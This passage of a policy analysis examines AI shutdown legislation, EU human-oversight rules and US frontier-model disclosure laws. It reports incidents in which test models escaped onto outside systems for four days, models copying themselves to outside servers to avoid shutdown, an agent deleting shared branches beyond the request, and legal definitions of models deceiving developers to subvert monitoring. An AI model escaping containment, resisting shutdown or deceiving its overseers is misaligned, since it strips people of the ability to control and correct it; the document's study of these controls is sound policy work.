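It is also unclear whether the bill covers the unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering systems offered to third parties, which would exclude that model. But the third-party condition appears in the definition of a covered company, while the definition of covered technology refers only to the cost of computing. One could therefore argue that a company covered because of the products it sells must also be able to shut down its unreleased models. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the duties apply only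 to the technology that brought the company under the law.

The exclusion for structured testing is a bigger obstacle. The models were taking a test when they got out, so the whole episode arguably falls within it. However, the bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. That argument might succeed if the exclusion covered only red-teaming, but it also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

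Even without the exclusion, the episode would have to match one of the four kinds of incident. Neither Nairametrics nor Broadband Breakfast reports that the models resisted a shutdown instruction, hid from a monitor or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The remaining kind is loss of control, which depends on whether the models pursued an unintended goal. Although OpenAI did not want them to break into another company, the test prompted them to find and exploit security flaws, and they may have been trying to pass it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, takes this view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it".

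The emergency power would also have come too late. The models were loose on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the incident, and the department could not have ordered a shutdown before learning of it. OpenAI presumably could have stopped its own models at any point in those four days, but it needed a way to notice sooner that they had left the test.

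The testing exclusion is useful because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and without it every successful experiment of this kind would be a reportable incident. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face case by ending the exclusion once a model affects systems outside the test environment. This would matter for other companies too. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* describes tests at Anthropic in which models reached real systems because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures that summer.

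### Copies that nobody can recall

All four of the bill's capabilities work only on a model that the company runs, not on copies of the weights held elsewhere. Such copies are easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A developer that has released its weights can take down the file, ask other websites to remove it and change the licence, but none of this deletes the copies that people have already downloaded. Users also retrain and compress models, so a search for the original file would miss many modified versions. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and a thief has more reason to hide them. In a piece from his office, Rep. Ted Lieu compares the bill's kill switch to remotely erasing a stolen iPhone, but a phone can be erased only when it connects to a network and accepts the command, and copied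 weights have no such link to their developer.

The bill mentions weights mainly as a factor the department must consider when it updates its definitions. If the department exempted open-weight models, a company could escape the shutdown duty by publishing its weights. If it included them and required every copy to stop, no company could comply. It would be feasible to require only that each company be able to stop the copies it hosts. The definition of a covered company refers to whoever operates a model, regardless of who trained it, so this duty could extend to large cloud providers that sell access to someone else's open-weight model. It would not reach people who run the model on their own machines, so any effective control over those copies has to come before the release.

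A model might also copy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, says in the sponsors' press release that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to avoid shutdown by copying themselves to outside servers. The bill treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as an example of loss of control. Such access could trigger a report and an order to the company, but the order would not stop a copy running elsewhere. A company's ability to shut a model down therefore depends partly on whether the model tries to escape and how well the company protects the weights.

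### Services that depend on the model

Stopping a model may also stop services that rely on it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which scans a doctor should read first. If the provider shuts the model down at midnight, the hospital needs another way to sort the scans by morning. An earlier version might work, but it could be less accurate or have the same fault that led to the shutdown. The hospital would have to test the fallback in advance. The bill calls for the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backups, but it does not require customers to have a backup ready.

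A company also needs ways to stop part of a service without stopping all of it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models applied only to foreign nationals, but led to a global shutdown because the company could not check its users' nationality at scale. The episode showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. It also suggests that the bill's third capability, suspending particular accounts or uses, may be the most valuable, since it could stop one dangerous user without cutting off a hospital that uses the same model.

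Some security specialists would place the controls on individual agents. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible to build today and that organisations should control their own agents. They can give each agent its own identity and limited permissions, then revoke its access to a particular system if it misbehaves. In the TechRadar article, an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that this kind of containment would have done more to prevent the recent incidents than an emergency shutdown power. That is probably right, but once agents have escaped, the company still needs a way to stop the model behind them.

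Attackers could target the shutdown control itself. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1990s US government plan for encryption devices that officials could unlock. Critics of that plan feared that others would find a way to use the government's access. The comparison is only partly fair, because the bill leaves the controls with the company and does not require it to give officials a way to operate them. But a company that built a single control that could stop every customer's service would still have to protect it from intruders and disgruntled employees.

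### Who decides, and on what grounds

Supporters argue that shutdown should not depend on a company's goodwill. In the sponsors' press release, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can actually stop their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies with reliable ways to stop their systems will move faster and win customers. If he is right, many companies will build shutdown mechanisms without being required to, and the law would matter mostly for making the others do so and for checking that the mechanisms work. The release also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though it is harder to agree on when to use it.

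Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bill answers the first question fairly well, since it gives the decision to the company in ordinary cases and to the Secretary of Homeland Security in an emergency. It is vaguer about what a shutdown covers, because it does not specify whether an order against one model would extend to earlier versions or to products built on it. Their objection about when a shutdown would be justified is the hardest to meet.

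The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" is hard to apply. An investigator would have to infer a model's goal from what it did. A model that deletes a customer's files might have misunderstood the request, made an ordinary mistake or pursued some aim of its own. The developer and the operator may also intend different goals. A criminal operating a model to commit fraud intends that goal, but the developer does not, and the bill does not specify whose intention counts.

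The bill's examples of loss of control, such as altering safety restrictions without permission or subverting a monitoring mechanism, are more practical because an investigator could often confirm them from logs. But the bill presents them as examples of pursuing an unintended goal, so a company could admit that its system did one of these things and still dispute what goal it was pursuing. Counting such acts as loss of control regardless of the goal would remove that dispute, although minor cases would then need an exemption.

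Limiting officials' discretion also makes it harder for them to act early. Lieu describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. The press release cites the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as another problem that the bill addresses. The government was concerned about those models' hacking ability, but a dangerous ability is not by itself one of the four covered incidents. Letting the Secretary act on risk alone would fix this, but it would also make it easier to shut down a model on weak evidence.

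The government's dealings with Anthropic make political misuse a realistic concern. Earlier in 2026 it tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", which Alan Rozenshtein calls legally dubious in Lawfare. He finds the June order more legally plausible. It probably relied on export rules that let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. The bill's defined incidents, reports to Congress and court review would improve on this process. However, the bill would not stop a future administration from using the export rules instead, and the first appeal would go to the department that issued the order.

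Thierer worries instead that companies would meet the government's minimum and then stop competing on safety. This could happen with any minimum standard. This objection is a stronger argument against a detailed list of approved shutdown switches than against a general duty to have one that works.

### Shutting down data centres instead

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to place the duty on data centres. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations to give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system it hosts.

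| | AI Kill Switch Act | British amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be ready to act | The company operating the model | The data centre's operator |
| Trigger for an order | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | The minister has reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a security or operational compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Preparation | Four technical capabilities | Shutdown equipment, secure communication channels and regular exercises |
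| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, with steps to arrange a debate |
| Restarting | No conditions | Incident reporting and measures to prevent a recurrence |

The British approach could apply to a stolen or open-weight model, because whoever runs the model needs computers, no matter who trained it. It would also cover data centres used for training. But shutting down a whole data centre would cut off every other customer there, and a company that rents out machines may not know which of them is running the dangerous model.

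If the shutdown duty followed the wider bill's size thresholds, it could also miss a stolen copy of a model running at a small site. The bill regulates independent data centres only if their computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for those that serve only their owner's needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. One or two servers with eight AI chips each can run a very large model on a few tens of kilowatts, far below either threshold.

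Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system quickly. Their study considers the case where a power cut would be most useful, a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. Even then, officials might struggle to locate the system, and backup generators or batteries could keep it running, as on-site power did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. The British amendment is less open to this criticism, because it would have required operators to install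 the equipment and practise using it.

Sobel's amendment had 11 other backers from several parties but no government endorsement, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists it among the proposals before the House of Commons on 16 June 2026. The bill had moved to the House of Lords by the next day, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a kill switch there. The government rejected his proposal, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good reason to doubt that a British switch could contain a model worldwide, but it is a weaker objection to Sobel's amendment, which was meant to stop a dangerous system inside a British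 data centre.

On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment, aimed at learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the amendment for giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The amendment lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident this would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her (Miller, *Cyber security*).

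## Requiring human oversight of individual decisions

When a hiring system wrongly rejects an applicant, somebody has to notice the mistake and reverse it. Shutting down the whole model would be a poor remedy. The EU's AI Act requires companies to make such corrections possible for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. The duties fall on both the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

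### What the AI Act asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
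- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

If a system identifies people from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

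The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the two articles leave a gap, because providers must design oversight measures but deployers need not put them into practice. This reading is debatable. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and it leaves them free to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A court could read that wording as requiring deployers to implement the measures.

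It is harder to tell whether the oversight works. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just someone who is present. But a regulator mostly sees procedure, such as whether the deployer appointed and trained someone. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into more specific questions for hiring systems, including when a person should override the output, how the system alerts that person and how it logs what they did. An inspector could examine the answers, but a log of overrides does not show the errors that nobody caught.

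Testing the overseers would be one way to find those errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training them on cases known to be wrong. A regulator could ask deployers to slip similar cases into the normal workload and report how many the overseers catch.

### Control before the event, oversight after it

The Act uses "human oversight" for several different activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which takes place before or during an action and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which either reviews actions afterwards or sets policy. A bank exercises control when it blocks a suspicious payment, and oversight when it discovers the fraud the next day and reverses the payment. By these definitions, the powers to override and stop a system are mostly forms of control, although the Act calls them oversight.

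Reviewing decisions later can work well if someone can detect mistakes and undo them at a reasonable cost, but human control works only if the person understands what is happening and can react before the harm occurs. Manheim and Homewood point out that a car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone to supervise. They also doubt that people can meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software as they happen, since even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

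Manheim and Homewood add that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result provides only the appearance of oversight. They want developers and deployers to show why a particular form of oversight is adequate for a particular risk, and they accept that sometimes no form will be.

### Whether people override when they should

Article 14 assumes that people who can override a system will often do so when it is wrong. Bauer cites a crossover study, published in 2023, that bears on this assumption. To decide whether a ligament had ruptured, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each read the same 200 knee scans twice, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomised which round came first and left two weeks between them.

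With the AI's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5 per cent, the clinician had been right without the AI but gave a wrong answer after seeing its wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. The AI also corrected 833 errors, about six times the 132 attributed to automation bias.

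An oversight rule matters most when the AI is wrong. The study's breakdown of results implies that on the readings the AI got wrong, clinicians were wrong about 23 per cent of the time without the AI and 33 per cent of the time with it. Their power to override the AI was worth having, because they still reached the right answer in two-thirds of these cases, but seeing its answer made them more likely to make a mistake.

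Warning the clinicians about the problem did not solve it. Before the test, the researchers showed them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system when the confidence displayed beside a diagnosis was low. But when the stated confidence was 25 per cent, the clinicians were less accurate with the AI than without it. The researchers later interviewed 20 of them, and none thought that the AI had misled them.

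The study took place in a laboratory, where clinicians had no patients to examine and only one injury to look for. Some of the 132 errors may also have occurred because people sometimes change their minds when they read a difficult scan twice. In about 0.8 per cent of readings, clinicians who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. The AI's advice is unlikely to explain many of those changes, so 45.5 per cent is probably an overestimate.

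People who supervise AI agents have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained silent defects, which give no obvious sign that something is wrong. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. A deployer therefore could not show that its oversight works by citing the number of checks its staff perform or how confident they are.

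Both studies measured how well people did on an assigned task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks like these or is largely conceptual. In real work, people might be more careful when a patient could be harmed, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overseers with throughput targets have real authority only if overriding the system does not harm their careers. If a clerk has to process 80 loan applications a day and each override takes 20 minutes to justify, the clerk will soon learn to agree with the system. Article 26 requires that overseers have authority and support but does not mention workload.

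### Why agents are harder to oversee

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not automatically treat an agent as high-risk, so many agents will fall outside these rules. For those the rules do cover, the number of decisions is a problem. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours, so the company would need more than two full-time reviewers for a single agent. The agent would also have to wait for each approval. There would be little point in using it unless people would take much longer to do the work themselves.

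| Share of actions reviewed | Reviews a day | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 50% | 1,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 50 minutes |
| 0.8% | 16 | 8 minutes |

Reviewing actions afterwards avoids the delay, but some actions cannot be undone. Gardhouse and colleagues note that rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after such an action. They also describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine for a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A reviewer might have approved any one of those discounts without noticing that the business was failing.

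Many users already choose not to review every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents. New users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with monitoring, which may be a sensible use of their time.

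People who approve each step an agent takes may stop paying attention, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93 per cent of agents' requests for permission. That figure alone does not prove fatigue, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

### Approving only consequential actions

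One response is to require approval only for actions that could do serious damage. Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. At that rate, the agent in the example would need 16 reviews a day, which would take eight minutes.

The time saved depends heavily on the job. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* reports that nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data was software engineering, where people can test and reverse most changes. If half of an agent's actions were emails to customers, a person would still need more than eight hours a day to approve those emails.

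Asking for fewer approvals can also be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, finds that the safest policy refers only some actions to a person, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Suppose, for example, that 10 of 2,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer who sees all 2,000 might get so tired that they catch only 40 per cent of the harmful ones, or four. If a filter instead selects 100 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, a more alert reviewer who catches 90 per cent of those eight would stop about seven, even though the filter missed two.

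Deciding which actions are consequential is difficult. Each of the vending machine's discounts was trivial on its own, so a rule based on the size or reversibility of each action would have allowed them.

### Setting limits in advance

People can also set limits on a system's actions before it starts running. Manheim and Homewood point to autopilots that pilots may use only within set altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, and to medical infusion pumps with fixed dose ranges. These practices are well established, but people still monitor the equipment, and mistakes and alert fatigue still cause failures. The limits also depend on engineers understanding the system and its surroundings. A company can easily cap an agent's spending at €500 a day, but it cannot write a comparable limit on actions that would embarrass it.

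Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose a broader version for agents. Before the agent starts, the person responsible specifies its purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Afterwards, that person inspects the records and revises the instructions.

One example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students who need supervision. A reviewer wouldn't see the problem in any single refusal, but could see it by inspecting the whole week and then tell the agent to give students priority.

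Baum and colleagues argue that this approach is compatible with Article 14, but their case is philosophical and they do not test it on real overseers. They acknowledge that the approach could become "oversight theatre", in which a company keeps impressive records without changing how the agent behaves. They also say that current agents do not appear to meet its technical conditions. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, companies should wait to deploy them.

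### Using AI to help with oversight

Another AI system can check far more actions than a person can. Anthropic has built such a system, a classifier that sorts its coding agent's actions into those to allow and those to block. It is designed to prevent incidents like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a software project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies.

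Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar classifier in the company's coding tool. The classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. These figures suggest that such tools place few demands on users. They do not measure how many harmful actions the classifier allows, which a regulator would most need to know.

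Some evidence from medicine suggests that a second system can help people avoid relying on bad advice. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that a model that withholds unreliable predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. The researchers in the knee study estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on 16 high-risk scans would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the errors they attributed to automation bias, while losing 3.2 per cent of the AI's corrections. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6 per cent. This was a simulation using the same readings that the researchers had used to decide which diagnoses to hide, so the benefit might be smaller with new scans.

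An AI reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, particularly if both use the same model. Choosing a reviewer from a different developer should reduce this risk. The deployer could also have a person recheck a random sample of the actions the reviewer allowed. In the earlier example, rechecking 40 actions a day would take 20 minutes.

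## What disclosure laws require

A hospital that checks a model's recommendations learns little about the model beyond how it performs on the hospital's own cases. The developer knows much more, such as whether the model has tried to evade monitoring and how it performed in tests of its ability to help someone build a weapon. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to share some of this information, and the EU has its own rules for general-purpose models.

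The laws impose four main duties, which differ in what the developer discloses and who receives it:

- In its safety framework, the developer sets out its general approach for the public.
- In a model report, it describes one model to the public at the time of release.
- In a confidential risk summary, it informs the government about dangers from models that it uses internally, including ones it has not released.
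- In an incident report, it alerts the government within hours or days that something has gone wrong.

The developer writes all of these documents itself. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers or violations, since employees may know what the company has left out.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

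Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
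- evade the control of its developer or user

A hiring model that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants falls outside this definition.

The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which the law defines by revenue. Each must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. Five deal directly with risk: how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, involves outside evaluators, and manages the risks of internal use. The other five are industry standards, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and updates to the framework. The company must describe how it "approaches" each topic, so one that rarely used outside evaluators could presumably say so and comply.

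A developer must publish a model report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They may put all this in the system card, a document many developers already publish with a new model.

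A company needs no such report for a model it uses only internally. Instead, every three months a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office. If models keep improving as fast as METR estimated at Anthropic, a summary sent on time could still describe a model that the company has already replaced.

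Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

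Under SB 53, deception is the only category of incident that developers must report when nobody has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights and had not yet used them to hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require a report. The law exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was meant to elicit it, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act exempts all structured testing. A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary hacking test could therefore still trigger a report under SB 53.

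The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted information for five years.

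SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. METR's finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in a risk report would not be enough to prove a violation, because a poorly supported conclusion can still be honest.

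### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

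The differences in New York's law mostly give regulators more information or more power. A large developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must also agree to any change in the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could require more reporting without a new statute. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts, and they pay for the office's work.

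Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, like New York's, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare models, and undergo an annual independent audit. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

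### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this, as AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Article 55 adds duties on risk, incidents and cybersecurity for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

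The Code's safety chapter turns the duties in Article 55 into detailed commitments. Regulators assume that a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this gives companies a reason to sign. A company that does not sign has to show compliance another way.

A company that signs the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must define measurable levels of risk in its framework, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far. Within five business days of approving the framework, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

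The model report also goes to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market. It is far more demanding than California's. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It must provide all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

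Signatories also agree not to proceed with a model unless they determine that its risks are acceptable. The state laws have no equivalent rule, although a company could put one in its framework and would then have to follow it.

The public sees much less than the EU's regulator does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. The American states guarantee the public more information than the EU does, though they give their regulators less.

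| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public from 2028 | Unredacted to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Model report | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable risk summaries | Unredacted to the AI Office; public summary if necessary |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary every three months | The same, unless the office agrees to another schedule | The same, unless the agency agrees to another schedule | Part of the framework and model report |
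| Whistleblower protection in the measure | Yes | No | Yes | Only as an example of a healthy risk culture |

### Holding companies to their own rules

Legislators rarely know enough to specify which tests a frontier model should pass, and any test they chose might be outdated before the law took effect. SB 53 therefore lets each large developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, but requires it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing them. The legislature noted that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Under the law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined.

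Companies can comply with these laws more easily if their promises are vague. Suppose one company promises to "apply appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Another promises not to release such a model until two outside teams have each spent 100 hours trying and failing to get past its safeguards. If the second company releases its model after each team has spent only 60 hours, it has broken the law. The first could release its model with no outside testing and still argue that its safeguards were appropriate. The more careful company has taken on more legal risk, so its lawyers have a reason to make the next version of its framework less specific.

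A company can also weaken its framework without approval or advance notice, since SB 53 only requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Under this wording, a company could drop a safeguard, release a model the following week and publish the change two weeks after that. The model report might reveal the missing safeguard, but only if its summary was detailed enough.

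There are several ways to make the promises more specific. New York's "in detail" standard helps, and the Code's requirement for measurable risk levels goes further. One New York State Senate bill would require regulators to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Another would have an outside verifier identify the parts of a framework that need more clarity or detail.

Minimum standards would bring back the original problem, because someone in government would have to decide what counts as good enough. But the standards would not need to settle every technical question. A regulator could require each company to name the test it uses, the result that would stop a release and the person who makes the decision, while leaving the company to choose all three. Anyone could then check whether the company's commitment was specific enough to be broken.

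### Protecting employees who report problems

An employee may know that a published summary left out a worrying test, or that managers decided not to report an incident. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the claim and reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to address it.

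These protections cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the law's computing threshold, so they extend to some dangers that the company does not have to report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give an employee who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive that report.

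An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This matters because a company can usually find another reason for firing someone.

SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no safety role might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but they may have less protection when they report something dangerous but legal. SB 53 also does not list journalists or the public among the recipients of protected reports.

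Illinois has similar protections, but its whistleblower section omits California's rule about the burden of proof. The Act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, so someone seeking these reports could argue that they are not exempt. New York removed whistleblower protections from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

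The EU's Code lists protection against retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, and leaves existing EU whistleblower law in place. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter thought this left a gap. When the Commission published the Code, these experts recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, with anonymous communication and deadlines for a response.

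### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies may fear that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, such as an efficient training method. The state laws address this by allowing redactions, and the EU by sending the full documents only to a regulator. Redactions protect companies well, but the developer decides what is secret. A company could remove an embarrassing test result by calling it commercially sensitive, and neither the public nor California's emergency office would automatically see the original. The Senate bill on outside verifiers would have those verifiers check the redactions too.

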